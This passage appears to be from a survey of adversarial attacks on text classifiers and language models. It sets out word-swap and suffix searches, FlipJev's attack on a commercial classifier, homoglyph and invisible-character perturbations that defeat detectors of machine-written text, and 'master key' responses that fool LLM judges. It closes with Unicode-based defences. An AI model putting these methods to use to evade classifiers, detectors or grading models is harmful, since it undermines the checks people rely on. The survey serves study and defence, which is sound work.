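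After restoring words, the attacks continue in different ways. HLBB, which Guo and colleagues call HLA, runs a genetic algorithm on the flipped text. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack represent words as embeddings and use the model's decisions to estimate which direction leads back towards the original, as a rough substitute for a gradient.

LBA's designers argue that these methods waste queries because they settle one position at a time and don't return to it. LBA instead wanders among the positions that the random start changed. In each step it picks one of them at random, proposes a random synonym there, and computes an acceptance rate before it contacts the model:

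acceptance rate = min(1, π(new) · g(current | new) / (π(current) · g(new | current)))

Here π is a text's estimated promise, the product of two numbers. One reflects how often changes at that position have flipped the decision. The other is a weighted score that rises with similarity to the original, grammatical correctness and fluency, and falls with the number of changed words. The factor g is a correction based on similarity. LBA compares the rate with a random number and queries the model only if the rate is higher, so rejected proposals use no queries. The formula comes from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw from a distribution that one cannot sample directly. Its usual guarantee does not clearly apply here, because π changes during the search and LBA does not draw its proposals from g.

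Guo and colleagues gave all the hard-label attacks the same random start, so they all had the same success rate on film reviews, 90.66% with 50 queries and 94.61% with 150. The attacks differ in how close they get to the original text. The table shows the average percentage of words each one changed when attacking BERT.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA | 30.95 | 27.17 | 24.14 |
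| TextHoaxer | 21.56 | 16.91 | 15.76 |
| LeapAttack | 23.63 | 16.96 | 14.66 |
| HQA-Attack | 25.15 | 16.23 | 14.42 |
| LBA | 14.03 | 12.41 | 12.05 |

LBA's advantage over the other attacks is large when queries are scarce and shrinks as the number of queries grows. The advantage was larger on long film reviews, where LBA changed 4.21% of the words with 400 queries and the next best attack changed 14.14%.

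The hard-label attacks succeeded on 91% of the short reviews within 50 queries, compared with 14% for TextFooler, even though they had less information. Their success rate is higher because they start with a heavily rewritten text that already counts as a success, then use the remaining queries to bring it closer to the original. TextFooler starts from the original and has no successful text until the model's answer flips.

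### Starting from the original after all

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual approach, which it calls "outside-in". It looks for a small set of words that keeps the model's answer the same even when the search randomly blanks out other words. In the film-review phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping both "great" and "character" was enough to do this, while keeping "great" alone was not. The attack then replaces words from this set with synonyms. Because it tests words in combination, it can find pairs that a one-at-a-time ranking misses.

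PivotAttack compares candidate sets of words with few queries by treating the task as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines. Each set is a machine, and each pull is a query on a text that keeps the set's words and changes others. The KL-LUCB algorithm directs the pulls to the sets that are hardest to tell apart. This stage may use up to 80% of the allowed queries.

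The paper describes the estimates as rigorous, but its settings formally guarantee only that the chosen set is within 0.9 of the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 15%. The experiments are better evidence that choosing the words carefully helps, though most successes do not depend on it. When Liang and colleagues replaced the chosen set with a random one, the success rate within 100 queries against an older type of neural network fell from 50.6% to 46% on film reviews, and from 16.8% to 13.7% on longer Yelp reviews.

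With 100 queries, PivotAttack flipped BERT's classification of 47.5% of the film reviews, compared with 41.3% for the next best attack, HyGloadAttack. The two attacks tied at 9.7% on Yelp reviews, though PivotAttack changed half as many words.

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) combines attacks without changing them. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so OASIS runs three in a fixed order with a shared budget of 1,000 queries. If one fails, the next starts again from the original text. A result counts only if it changes at most 10% of the words and has a similarity score of at least 0.9. Chen and colleagues chose the order with an evolutionary search on 100 film reviews, then used it unchanged on other models and datasets. The search used 30 chains in each of ten generations, but seven attacks allow only 210 ordered chains of three, so it could have tried them all.

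The best chain runs HQA-Attack, VIWHard and TextHacker. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open language model, it succeeded on 42.0% of short film reviews, compared with 37.5% for the best single attack. The gain was larger against a simpler classifier, from 36.5% to 52.3%. On questions from Yahoo, the chain succeeded 56.5% of the time against Qwen2.5 and HQA-Attack alone 55.8%, a difference too small to mean much. Another chain that began with HQA-Attack scored 49.5% there, although adding attacks after the first should never lower the success rate. Either the results vary by several points between runs or the two experiments differed.

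Success rates from separate papers are even harder to compare. LeapAttack flipped BERT's classification of 93.57% of film reviews with 100 queries in the LBA experiments and 37.6% in PivotAttack's. The limit on changed words probably explains most of the gap, since LeapAttack changed 17% of the words on average in the first case and 5% in the second.

### FlipJev, a search on a commercial model

Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, answers a developer's question about a text, such as whether a news item is about sports. It returns a probability for each permitted answer in about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker can collect scores quickly. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) tried to turn Jev's correct "yes" answers into "no" by adding a suffix of at most 32 tokens to the text. The attack cannot change the developer's question, which is sent in a separate field.

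Other attacks on Jev use a language model to write the adversarial texts, which is slower than Jev itself. FlipJev edits words at random, which takes almost no time. The search repeats these steps:

1. Keep the 16 best suffixes found so far.
2. Make 64 new ones from them, drawing on better suffixes more often. Most get one to three edits, which insert, delete, replace or move words or combine two suffixes. The edits grow more drastic when progress stalls.
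3. Query Jev once for each new suffix and rank the results. Suffixes that flip the answer come first, then those with a higher probability of "no", less a small penalty for length.
4. When the best suffix crosses 0.5, query it three more times and accept it only if at least two of these answers also flip. Then try to shorten it.

Step 4 needs the extra queries because Jev returns slightly different probabilities when the same request is repeated. A budget of 2,000 queries allows about 31 generations. On emails, a search of that size took 1.5 to 2.6 minutes and cost about $0.10.

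In a small test on three emails with 1,500 queries each, the full search flipped one answer and raised the probability of "no" to 0.48 on the other two. Hill climbing, which keeps only one suffix, also flipped one answer but reached only 0.25 and 0.26 on the others. Random edits that ignored Jev's answers never raised the probability above 0.07. Three emails are too few to rank the first two methods, but using Jev's answers clearly helped.

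The main experiment used nine ordinary classification tasks, with 20 texts per task that Jev had classified correctly and with confidence. The search flipped 58 of the 180 answers, or 32%. The rate varied from 5% for recognising descriptions of companies to 65% for recognising questions about people.

Liu and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes, the counterpart of universal triggers when the search has access only to the model's scores. They scored each candidate by its average effect on ten training texts, then tested the best one on unseen texts. The nine suffixes, one per task, flipped the model's answer on 114 of 264 unseen texts (43%). A neutral note of similar form flipped none, and neither did plain instructions to give the wrong answer.

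The universal suffixes did better than suffixes made for a single text, but finding them also took more queries. A universal search could test 5,000 candidates on ten texts each, or 50,000 queries in total.

### Why the suffixes work, and where else

Most of the universal suffixes resemble a garbled second question about whether the negative answer is right, and none gives the model an instruction. To find out what makes the suffixes work, Liu and colleagues altered them and tested again on the same unseen texts. This time, the original suffixes flipped the model's answer on 46% of the texts. Shuffling the words or removing the word for the negative answer reduced this to zero, and replacing that word with its opposite reduced it to 3%.

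These drops overstate how fragile the suffixes are. On most tasks the average probability of "no" with the suffix was only between 0.50 and 0.55, so weakening the suffix slightly could undo many flips. The ablation counts only flips and doesn't show how far the probabilities fell.

The tests with different wordings of the developer's question are more informative. Liu and colleagues added a warning that the text is untrusted and that Jev should ignore any instructions in it. If the suffixes worked as instructions, this should have helped, but the number of flipped texts rose from 122 to 155. The warning, which happened to share some words with the suffixes, cut the flips from 42 to 7 on four tasks but raised them to nearly every text on the other five. When Jev had to choose between two named options instead of judging a statement true or false, the suffixes from those five tasks flipped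 no texts, though a new search against the two-option format found others that worked. Jev seems to react to particular word patterns, much as the SNLI models reacted to "nobody".

Such patterns can carry over from one task to another, because the same model handles all of them. Liu and colleagues tried each suffix on the other eight tasks. On average, a suffix flipped the model's answer for 18% of the texts, and the rate was below 20% in 51 of the 72 pairings of suffix and task. The suffix found on full-length research papers was the exception. It flipped 90% to 100% of the answers in five other tasks, including sports news and chemistry patents, but only half of those for the papers it was made for. The papers average 2,831 tokens and the texts in those five tasks fewer than 300, so the suffix had less text to outweigh. Length is only part of the explanation, since the suffix was less effective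 on two other tasks with short texts.

### How a search misleads its user

A search that tries thousands of texts will also find some that flip the model's answer only by chance. Suppose a suffix gives an average "no" probability of 0.47, and repeated answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.035, which is within the range Liu and colleagues measured on emails. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a single query exceeds 0.5 about 20% of the time. Also requiring two of three further queries to flip reduces the chance of a false success to about 2%. But if the search finds 50 such suffixes, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Testing the winning suffix again after the search ends addresses this problem. In FlipJev's main experiment, 50 of the 58 successful suffixes flipped at least six of ten fresh answers. Counting only these lowers the success rate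 from 32% to 28%.

Repeated queries don't prevent changes in meaning. In the LBA experiments, GPT-4o gave the original label to 91.5% of the unaltered short film reviews but only 66.2% of those altered by LBA, and the other hard-label attacks did no better. Ten volunteers, who read reviews altered with a larger budget, chose the original label 70.4% of the time. Many of the apparent successes on this dataset may therefore not be adversarial inputs. On long reviews, the volunteers chose the original label 90.6% of the time, probably because the changed words make up a smaller share of the text.

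Automatic quality checks miss some strange replacements. One text that OASIS accepted begins "coldly are now two signs", where the original presumably had "there". The sentence no longer makes sense, and "coldly" adds a negative tone that a sentiment classifier might reasonably consider. FlipJev avoids part of this problem by banning words related to the question, such as "team" or "league" when the question is about sports. No such list works for sentiment, since almost any added text can affect the tone. Liu and colleagues therefore left a set of film reviews out of their totals, although a universal suffix had flipped 13 of 30.

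A high success rate can also come from a weak model. PivotAttack was tested on Yahoo questions with a Qwen2.5 model that had not been trained for the task. The model chose the right class, out of ten, for only 23.7% of the questions. PivotAttack changed the model's answer on 93.5% of those, and every rival attack did so on more than 80%. Answers that were partly luck are easy to change, so these rates show little about how well the model would resist attack on a task it can do.

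It is also a mistake to treat a failed search as a sign of robustness. FlipJev's successful searches on single texts took a median of 1,380 queries, and the success rate was still rising when the budget of 2,000 ran out. A tester who stopped at 1,000 queries would have found fewer than half as many flips and saved about one minute and five cents per text.

The budget for one text can also leave out the earlier searches that produced a good starting text. FlipJev's searches on the nine tasks all began with the wording that had done best on emails. The researchers found that wording only after 16 earlier searches, five of them successful, had suggested its form. The email searches took 47,183 queries in total and cost $2.48. That is still cheap, but a tester who starts on an unfamiliar model without a good first text should expect to need more than 2,000 queries.

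## Why the search returns foreign letters, invisible characters and nonsense

FlipJev's suffixes consist of ordinary words, but many searches return texts that nobody would type. Their odd perturbations fall into seven kinds.

| Kind | What the search does | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | replaces a letter with a look-alike, such as Cyrillic а for Latin a | nothing, in most fonts |
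| Visible foreign letter | replaces a letter with a similar one, such as Greek ε for e | an odd letter in a readable word |
| Invisible character | inserts a code point that takes up no space, such as U+200B | nothing |
| Reordering code | stores the characters in a different order, with codes that restore the right order on screen | nothing |
| Deletion code | inserts a character followed by a backspace | nothing, if the software carries out the backspace |
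| Inserted punctuation | puts a dot or dash inside a word | what looks like a typing error |
| Meaningless token string | adds words or fragments that form no phrase | nonsense |

Several of these perturbations come from fraud and spam. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, traces homoglyphs to a fraudulent website from July 2000 whose address replaced the final l in PayPal with a capital I. Both letters are Latin, so a homoglyph does not need a second script. Invisible characters appeared in extortion emails and phishing links in 2018. *Fall of Giants* (2021) then tested them on commercial language services and counted 24 characters that an attacker could use. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019) presented an early automated attack using letters that look alike. The attack could change any character in a word and was meant to keep the word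 readable for people.

### One letter through the encoding

Replacing the first a in "paypal" (U+0061) with the Cyrillic а (U+0430) makes the word one byte longer in UTF-8, the encoding most software uses to store text, because UTF-8 uses one byte for a basic English letter and two for a Cyrillic one. The table shows the bytes in hexadecimal. Its last row is only an illustration, because every tokeniser splits words differently.

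| | All Latin | One Cyrillic letter |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 6 | 6 |
| Bytes | 70 61 79 70 61 6C | 70 D0 B0 79 70 61 6C |
| Tokens | paypal | p, а, y, pal |

Most current language models use byte-pair encoding. The tokeniser starts from single bytes or characters and joins neighbours according to a fixed list of merges, learned from the most frequent pairs in a sample of text. Suppose the list allows p and a to form "pa", then "pay" and "pal", and finally "paypal". If a Cyrillic а replaces the first a, its two bytes, D0 and B0, still join into one letter, because that pair is common in Russian. But the list has no merge for a Latin p and a Cyrillic а, so the tokeniser can still form "pal" but cannot form "pay" or "paypal".

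The model receives only an embedding for each token. The embedding for "paypal" reflects what the model learned about a payment company, while the four fragments appear in thousands of unrelated words. Older systems with a fixed dictionary lose even more, because they replace every unknown word with the same placeholder. Boucher reports that Google Translate at the time turned "paypal" into the company's name in Russian, but returned the Russian word for "father" when an a was Cyrillic.

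The other hidden codes do similar damage. An invisible character can split a word or add an unknown token between two normal ones. A backspace removes a character from the screen, but the model still receives both. Text reordered on the screen reaches the model in its stored order. In one of Boucher's examples, the screen shows "Send money to account 1234", but the stored digits are 4321, and the French translation names account 4321.

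### The Bad Characters experiments

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) builds adversarial inputs using only changes that leave the displayed text identical, or so similar that an average reader would not notice the difference. These changes fall into four classes: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. Deletions are the hardest to use in practice because most software does not copy deleted text to the clipboard, so the attacker has to send the raw code points to the model.

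Their search used differential evolution, in which each candidate is a list of numbers that fixes where the perturbations go and which characters they use. The program starts with 32 random lists and, for each one, repeats these steps:

1. Pick three other lists at random and call them a, b and c.
2. Compute a + F × (b − c) for each number in the lists, where F is a fixed weight. If a puts a homoglyph at position 12, b at 20 and c at 14, and F is 0.5, the new position is 15.
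3. Use a random selection of these new numbers and keep the old list's values for the rest.
4. Apply the perturbations, query the model, and replace the old list if the new one scores at least as well.

The search takes large steps while the lists differ widely, because b − c is large, and smaller steps as the lists grow alike. The experiments ran for at most ten rounds, or 32 + 10 × 32 = 352 queries if the program stores earlier scores. For translators, the score was the edit distance between the new and original translations. In most of the classifier tests, the search had access to the probabilities.

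Boucher and colleagues tested five open models and three commercial services, with up to five perturbations per text.

| Task | System | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French translation | Facebook's Fairseq model | 500 | quality fell with each added perturbation |
| Translation | Google Translate, Microsoft Azure | 20 | texts made for one service also harmed the other's translations |
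| Toxicity | IBM's classifier | 250 | performance fell by up to 75%; invisible characters had no effect |
| Toxicity | Google's Perspective | 50 | detection fell with each added perturbation |
| Inference | RoBERTa, a relative of BERT | 500 | accuracy fell significantly after one perturbation |
| Inference, chosen wrong answer | RoBERTa | 100 | up to 80.0% success with five perturbations |
| Recognising names | BERT | 500 | up to 90.2% success with five; invisible characters had no effect |
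| Recognising emotions | DistilBERT, a smaller BERT | 500 | up to 79.2% success with five; invisible characters had no effect |

Boucher and colleagues conclude that a single perturbation can significantly reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and that three functionally break most models. But invisible characters had no effect on three of the models. Boucher suspects that those models' tokenisers discard such characters, or that the models had seen them in training. A single perturbation uses one code point for a homoglyph or an invisible character, two for a deletion and ten for a reordering.

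Some of the success rates need adjusting. In the targeted inference test, the search aimed for each of the three answers in turn, including the correct one, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded without any attack. If all of those did succeed, an overall rate of 80% means the search reached about 70% of the wrong answers it aimed for. The name-recognition test counted a success if any token received the target label, and broken words produce more tokens that could receive it.

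The search itself may have contributed little, since almost any misplaced code point might be enough to confuse the model. When Boucher made adversarial inputs by hand, the first or second random perturbation usually worked, particularly on classifiers. Hiding the probabilities in the inference test lowered the best success rate only from 80.0% to 79.6%. Word swapping, by contrast, requires quite different methods depending on whether the attacker can see the model's scores or only its labels.

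With ten perturbations, the hidden changes fooled RoBERTa about as often as five earlier attacks whose changes readers can see, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug. The number of perturbations could go higher, because a hundred invisible characters look the same as one. The hidden changes also slow some systems down, and in the translation tests the search could at least double the time the model needed.

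Search engines failed for a simpler reason. They compare stored characters, so Google returned about 990 million results for "The meaning of life" and none for the same phrase with 250 invisible characters in it. Boucher ran that query before he notified the affected companies, so Google may behave differently now.

### Later attacks on letters and syllables

*Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced AdvChar, an attack that needs to change only about two characters per text. It targets classifiers that come with an interpreter, a program that highlights the words behind a decision. The attack uses the highlighting to rank the words, instead of deleting them one at a time. It then replaces one character per word with a similar-looking one that seldom appears in the model's input, until the classifier's answer flips. The attack stops if the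 ranking of the highlighted words changes too much, because a person checking the explanation might notice.

Across seven models, three interpreters and three datasets, AdvChar succeeded on 45% to 81% of texts. It changed between 1.6 and 3.0 characters on average in most settings, and 3.4 to 4.2 when it used the interpreter SHAP on news articles and Yahoo questions. On short film reviews, AdvChar with the interpreter LIME had an average success rate of 70% and changed 1.7 characters, while TextBugger had a success rate of 69% and changed about nine. The look-alike characters help explain this difference, but AdvChar also uses an interpreter's output, which TextBugger does not.

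Homoglyphs impair some detectors of machine-written text even more. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) compares its own detector with two established ones, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. The altered texts came from RAID, a public benchmark, not from a search against these detectors. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that each detector missed.

| Change to the text | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT | Luminol-AIDetect |
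|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| misspellings | 0.7 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| paraphrase | 13.8 | 17.1 | 18.7 |
| synonyms | 70.3 | 73.4 | 31.6 |
| invisible characters | 40.8 | 96.6 | 0.2 |
| homoglyphs | 97.9 | 97.9 | 0.6 |

Both established detectors use token probabilities from language models, and machine-written text tends to be predictable. Homoglyphs break words into improbable fragments, which probably makes the text look less predictable and therefore more human. Results on unaltered text in other languages support this explanation. Binoculars missed 0.3% of machine-written news in English but all of it in Russian, which La Cava and Tagarelli attribute to the way the tokeniser fragments such languages. Their own detector compares a text with a shuffled copy, and both versions contain the homoglyphs. It did slightly better on altered texts than on normal ones. La Cava and Tagarelli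 were testing rivals against their own detector, but a miss rate of 98% leaves little doubt about the rivals' weakness.

An attack can work without foreign characters. *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2024) introduces TSAttacker, which replaces whole syllables in Tibetan text. Tibetan words consist of one or more syllables, separated by a small mark. The attack draws replacements from a set of 7,652 syllables, considering only those whose embeddings lie within 45 degrees of the original's. Its reported success rates against six classifiers were 64% to 76%. In news titles, which average 16 syllables, it changed fewer than two.

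Those rates count every changed answer, including changes to texts that the model had already misclassified. On the sentiment task, one model's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 51.9%, while the attack changed its answer on 63.8% of all texts. Because the task has only two classes, the attack must have flipped 43.1% of the texts from right to wrong and 20.7% from wrong to right. By the definition used here, the attack success rate is 43.1 / 74.3, or 58%. The same calculation gives 59% for the larger model. Cao and colleagues measured quality only by the number of changed syllables, so some of these texts may have changed in meaning.

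*Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) lists two later Tibetan attacks. TSTricker takes its replacements from language models that fill in blanks, and TSCheater uses look-alike syllables. Human readers found the look-alike syllables the most acceptable of the methods compared in *TSCheater* (2024). These syllables differ from the originals only in small parts of letters, and according to the paper, the method should carry over to related writing systems such as Devanagari.

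### Most possible texts are strange

Searches return strange text partly because very few of the possible strings are fluent. A search that may choose any ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 has about 10⁴⁷ possible strings. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, gives a rough estimate of how many are fluent. A perplexity of 50 means that predicting the next token is, on average, as hard for the model as choosing among 50 equally likely ones. If ordinary prose has a perplexity of 50, there are about 50¹⁰, or 10¹⁷, fluent strings of ten tokens, so only about one string in 10³⁰ would read like English.

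The usual goal does not favour that one string. HotFlip and the trigger searches rank a change by its effect on the model's loss, which does not depend on whether a person could read the result. A search may pass through a fluent text by luck, but nothing keeps it there if a stranger one scores slightly better.

A search that inserted Unicode characters at random would pick one not used in basic English text more than 99.9% of the time, because basic English uses so few of them.

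The Bad Characters attack, however, returned homoglyphs and invisible codes because Boucher and colleagues let the search choose only from those characters, which they had selected because readers do not notice them. The search by Wallace and colleagues returned nonsense phrases because they didn't rule out nonsense, although they never asked for it.

The number of possible strange texts also cannot explain why a particular one works. Most nonsense has no effect, which is why FlipJev's random edits failed when the search ignored Jev's answers. Something in the model must respond to the particular oddity.

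### Broken words

The obvious explanation for why character changes work is that they disrupt the tokeniser. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applied the Bad Characters attack to fact-checking systems, also describes broken tokenisation as the attack's main effect. Its search often altered names and main verbs, which a system needs to match a claim with its evidence. This explanation also fits the three models that ignored invisible characters, if their tokenisers discarded those characters.

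AdvChar provides a test of this explanation because one of its seven target models, CANINE, has no tokeniser of this kind and reads characters directly. If broken tokens were the full explanation, CANINE should have been harder to fool than the others. With LIME as the interpreter, it was the easiest to fool on all three datasets, at 74%, 79% and 81%. With SHAP, it was about average. CANINE was also the least accurate model on two of the datasets and tied for last on the third, which may explain some of its weakness. Still, the attack worked on a model without such a tokeniser, and HotFlip had already fooled a classifier that read single characters.

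Unfamiliar characters can still mislead CANINE, which has no tokeniser. It receives five of the six characters in a word unchanged, but its training included few examples from which to learn that a word with one foreign letter means the same as the original. A tokeniser adds to the problem by turning one strange character into several misleading fragments.

### Tokens that the model barely learned

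Some tokens in a model's vocabulary hardly ever appeared in its training data. Developers usually build the tokeniser first, from a smaller sample of text, and a string that was common in that sample can be nearly absent from the training data. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which caused strange behaviour in language models. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents an automatic way to find such tokens.

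They start from the model's weights. Many models keep one table of embeddings for reading tokens and another for predicting them. If a token never appears in the input, training never pushes its reading embedding anywhere useful. It stays at its small initial value or shrinks towards zero, so an unusually short embedding is a warning sign. Other models use one table for both purposes. There, all unused tokens drift in a similar direction, because the model learns that none of them is ever the right prediction. Land and Bartolo take the average embedding of some tokens known to be unused, call it u, and compute

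distance = 1 − (e · u) / (|e| |u|)

for every other embedding e. A small distance means that e points the same way as the unused tokens.

Next they test the 2% of the vocabulary that looks most suspicious. They give the model repetitive prompts that would make any normal token very likely, and confirm a candidate if its probability still stays below 1%. For one open model, OLMo, they also tested the entire vocabulary and confirmed 191 tokens. The 2% shortlist had contained 175 of them.

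In most models, between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary was under-trained. The main cause appears to be a mismatch between the data used to train the tokeniser and the data used to train the model. GPT-NeoX, whose tokeniser and model were trained on the same text, had only 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokeniser but was trained on different data, had 200. These included "SolidGoldMagikarp", which was not confirmed as under-trained in GPT-2.

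These tokens help explain why control codes are so disruptive. In GPT-2, every basic control character except the newline appeared untrained, even the tab and the carriage return. That includes the backspace, which the Bad Characters deletions depend on. A model that has never learned what a backspace does cannot use it to delete the preceding character.

Under-trained tokens explain much less about nonsense phrases. If they make up between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary, a random string of 15 tokens has a 1.5% to 14% chance of containing at least one, so most nonsense contains none. A gradient search is also unlikely to favor them, at least in models with separate tables. The trigger search ranks a candidate by its embedding multiplied with the gradient, and an embedding close to zero gives a product close to zero, which is seldom extreme enough for the shortlist. The phrase "zoning tapping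 fiennes", for example, is an unusual combination of real words and names.

### Nonsense that the model can use

Statistical cues in the training data explain triggers such as "nobody", but some triggers also depend on word order. FlipJev's suffixes stopped working when their words were shuffled.

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, used the 2023 gradient search for chat models to find gibberish that makes a model produce a given coherent text. How well this worked depended on the length and perplexity of the target text. The model often gave the target text a higher probability (a lower loss) after the gibberish than after a request in plain English.

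This result is striking, but the comparison is not quite fair, because only the gibberish had been optimised for that purpose. A better comparison would use the best fluent prompt that an equally long search could find.

*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) starts with a natural prompt and searches for an unnatural one that leads the model to similar continuations. It found such twins for many natural prompts. Text that looks like noise to a person can therefore carry much the same information to the model as an ordinary sentence.

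If these strings have a structure of their own, the order of their tokens should matter, but the evidence is mixed. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites one study in which rearranging the tokens harmed machine-made prompts more than natural ones, and another in which machine-made prompts were more, less or equally sensitive to rearrangement depending on the model family. So some of these strings probably work as loose collections of cues, while others depend on token order as a sentence depends on word order.

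Language models that grade other models' answers can also react to content that should not affect the grade. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that stock responses, which it calls "master keys", led various judges to accept wrong answers on several datasets. The paper's own judges, called Master-RMs, resisted them.

### Whether an attack has to look odd

A detector of odd text is useful only if attackers cannot easily do without the oddity. Hidden characters are invisible to readers, so an attacker can use them to avoid human suspicion with almost no loss in success rate. However, software can easily find them by inspecting the code points.

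An attack can avoid leaving that trace. Synonyms made Binoculars miss 70.3% of machine-written texts and Fast-DetectGPT 73.4%. That is about 25 percentage points less than homoglyphs achieved, but far more than the few percent that these detectors miss without any attack. For Luminol-AIDetect the order was reversed, with a miss rate of 31.6% for synonyms and 0.6% for homoglyphs. Which kind of change works best depends on the target. (The 25 points are not an exact price for looking normal, because the benchmark's changes may also differ in how much of each text they affect.)

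One could measure how much a fluency requirement weakens an attack by running the same search with and without a penalty for improbable text. Cao and colleagues ran a comparable test of a similarity requirement. They repeated the Tibetan attack with the angle between the old and new syllables' embeddings limited to 30, 45 and 60 degrees. Wider limits raised the success rate but hardly changed the number of syllables replaced. The extra successes came from less similar syllables, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge may be poor substitutes.

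Results in English vary widely. TextFooler's success rate fell below 20% with stricter similarity limits and a grammar checker, while the gradient attack of Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues remained highly effective even though it includes a penalty for improbable text. The two attacks differ in so many ways that comparing them does not show how much requiring fluent text, by itself, reduces an attack's success.

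How much a fluency limit hinders the search depends partly on whether it applies at every step. Suppose a search changes one word at a time and has to get from "in fact" to "as ever". It must pass through "as fact" or "in ever", neither of which is fluent. A strict limit at every step would block both routes, even though the final phrase is good English. A penalty that the search can trade off against its other objectives, like the one in the gradient attack, lets it pass through one of these phrases to reach the fluent one.

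*Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) points out that the limits are only automatic substitutes for a human reader. They can therefore reject a text that a reader would accept.

On this evidence, nonsense phrases look odd mainly because nothing in the search discouraged oddness. Odd characters appear because someone chose them to deceive human readers, and an attacker who expects software to inspect the code points can choose something else. Avoiding both nonsense and odd characters may lower the success rate, sometimes severely, but synonym swaps and FlipJev's suffixes show that attacks can still succeed.

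## Checking and repairing the characters of an input

A program can find most hidden characters without a language model, because Unicode publishes the script and other properties of every code point. A pipeline for this first saves the original text. It then lists the code points and their scripts, flags invisible characters, looks for words that mix scripts, normalises the text, and replaces look-alikes with common letters. The last two steps come after the others because they change the characters that the earlier steps inspect.

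### Listing the code points

Suppose "free" in the prize message contains a Cyrillic letter and an invisible character. The word looks normal on screen, but a list of its code points shows both changes.

| On screen | Code point | Script | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | U+0066 | Latin | |
| r | U+0072 | Latin | |
| е | U+0435 | Cyrillic | second script in one word |
| nothing | U+200B | common to all scripts | invisible |
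| e | U+0065 | Latin | |

Boucher considers deleting a standard set of invisible characters enough for many applications. Other hidden codes need a different repair. If the screen shows "account 1234" but the stored digits are 4321, deleting the reordering codes leaves 4321, so the program has to apply Unicode's display rules and store the digits in the order they appear on screen. Deleting a backspace likewise leaves the character it should have removed, so the program has to carry out the deletion. It could also warn about backspaces, with few false alarms because hardly any normal input contains them.

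Some languages need invisible characters. Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with U+200C in it and "names of" without. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs U+200D to look right. The standard therefore allows these two characters only in certain positions, such as between two letters that would otherwise join in cursive writing. No pair of Latin letters meets these conditions, so a program that follows the rule accepts the Persian word and flags the same character inside "free". (Emojis need exceptions of their own, since some flags contain invisible characters.)

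The standard covers identifiers, such as user names and web addresses, where strict rules cause few problems. It does not restrict the characters in ordinary documents, so a tester who applies its rules to whole messages should first try them on a sample of harmless ones.

### Words that mix scripts

People who write in several languages often mix scripts within a sentence but rarely within a word. In Boucher's example, "Hello папа", the second word is entirely Cyrillic, and the phrase would be suspicious only if both a's were replaced with Latin ones.

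A program checks a word by looking up the set of scripts in which each character occurs and keeping only those that all the characters share. The source file *mixed script.rs* intersects these sets one character at a time. In "free", the f and r are Latin and the altered e is Cyrillic, so the characters share no script and the word is mixed. Digits and punctuation are compatible with every script. Japanese regularly combines three scripts, which count as a single system.

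The check for mixed scripts should come before normalisation. The micro sign in "5 µg" is common to all scripts, but normalisation can turn it into the Greek letter mu. The harmless unit would then look like a mixture of Greek and Latin.

Boucher warns against discarding words that mix scripts, because an attacker could exploit that too. If someone put a Cyrillic о into the "not" of "this mushroom is not safe to eat", the pipeline would delete the word and the translation would mean that the mushroom is safe to eat. He suggests stopping and raising an alarm where the application permits it. Otherwise, the program can convert the stray letters to the word's main script.

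A check for words that mix scripts misses words written entirely in look-alike letters from another script. All four letters of "cope", for example, have Cyrillic counterparts that look the same in most fonts. The check also misses substitutions within one script, such as a capital I for the lowercase l in "PayPal".

### What NFKC changes

Unicode often has more than one way to encode the same text. The letter Ç can be a single code point, or a C followed by a code point for the cedilla. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) calls these two encodings canonically equivalent, because they should always look and behave the same. A looser relation, compatibility equivalence, links characters that may look different, such as an ordinary 5 and a superscript 5.

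NFKC, one of four standard normalisation forms, removes both kinds of difference. It splits characters into their basic parts, puts accents in a fixed order, and rejoins letters and accents where a combined character exists.

| Input | After NFKC |
|---|---|
| C followed by a combining cedilla | Ç as one code point |
| the single character ﬁ | f and i |
| ſ, the old long s | s |
| a bold mathematical H | H |
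| 2⁵ | 25 |
| basic English letters | unchanged |
| Cyrillic а | unchanged |
| U+200B | unchanged |

NFKC undoes attacks that use mathematical or full-width letters, but not those that use the most familiar homoglyphs. For example, it does not change the Cyrillic а, because Unicode treats the Cyrillic and Latin letters as different even though they look alike.

NFKC normalization can also damage harmless text. For example, it turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. The Unicode Consortium says that programs must not apply NFKC blindly to arbitrary text, and compares it to converting everything to lower case, which helps with some comparisons but loses information.

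### The confusables table

Technical Standard 39 also comes with a table that assigns look-alike characters a common prototype. A program uses it to compute a skeleton for each string, in four steps that paultendo, in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, describes:

1. Split accented letters into letters and separate accents.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Replace every character with its prototype from the table.
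4. Split accented letters again.

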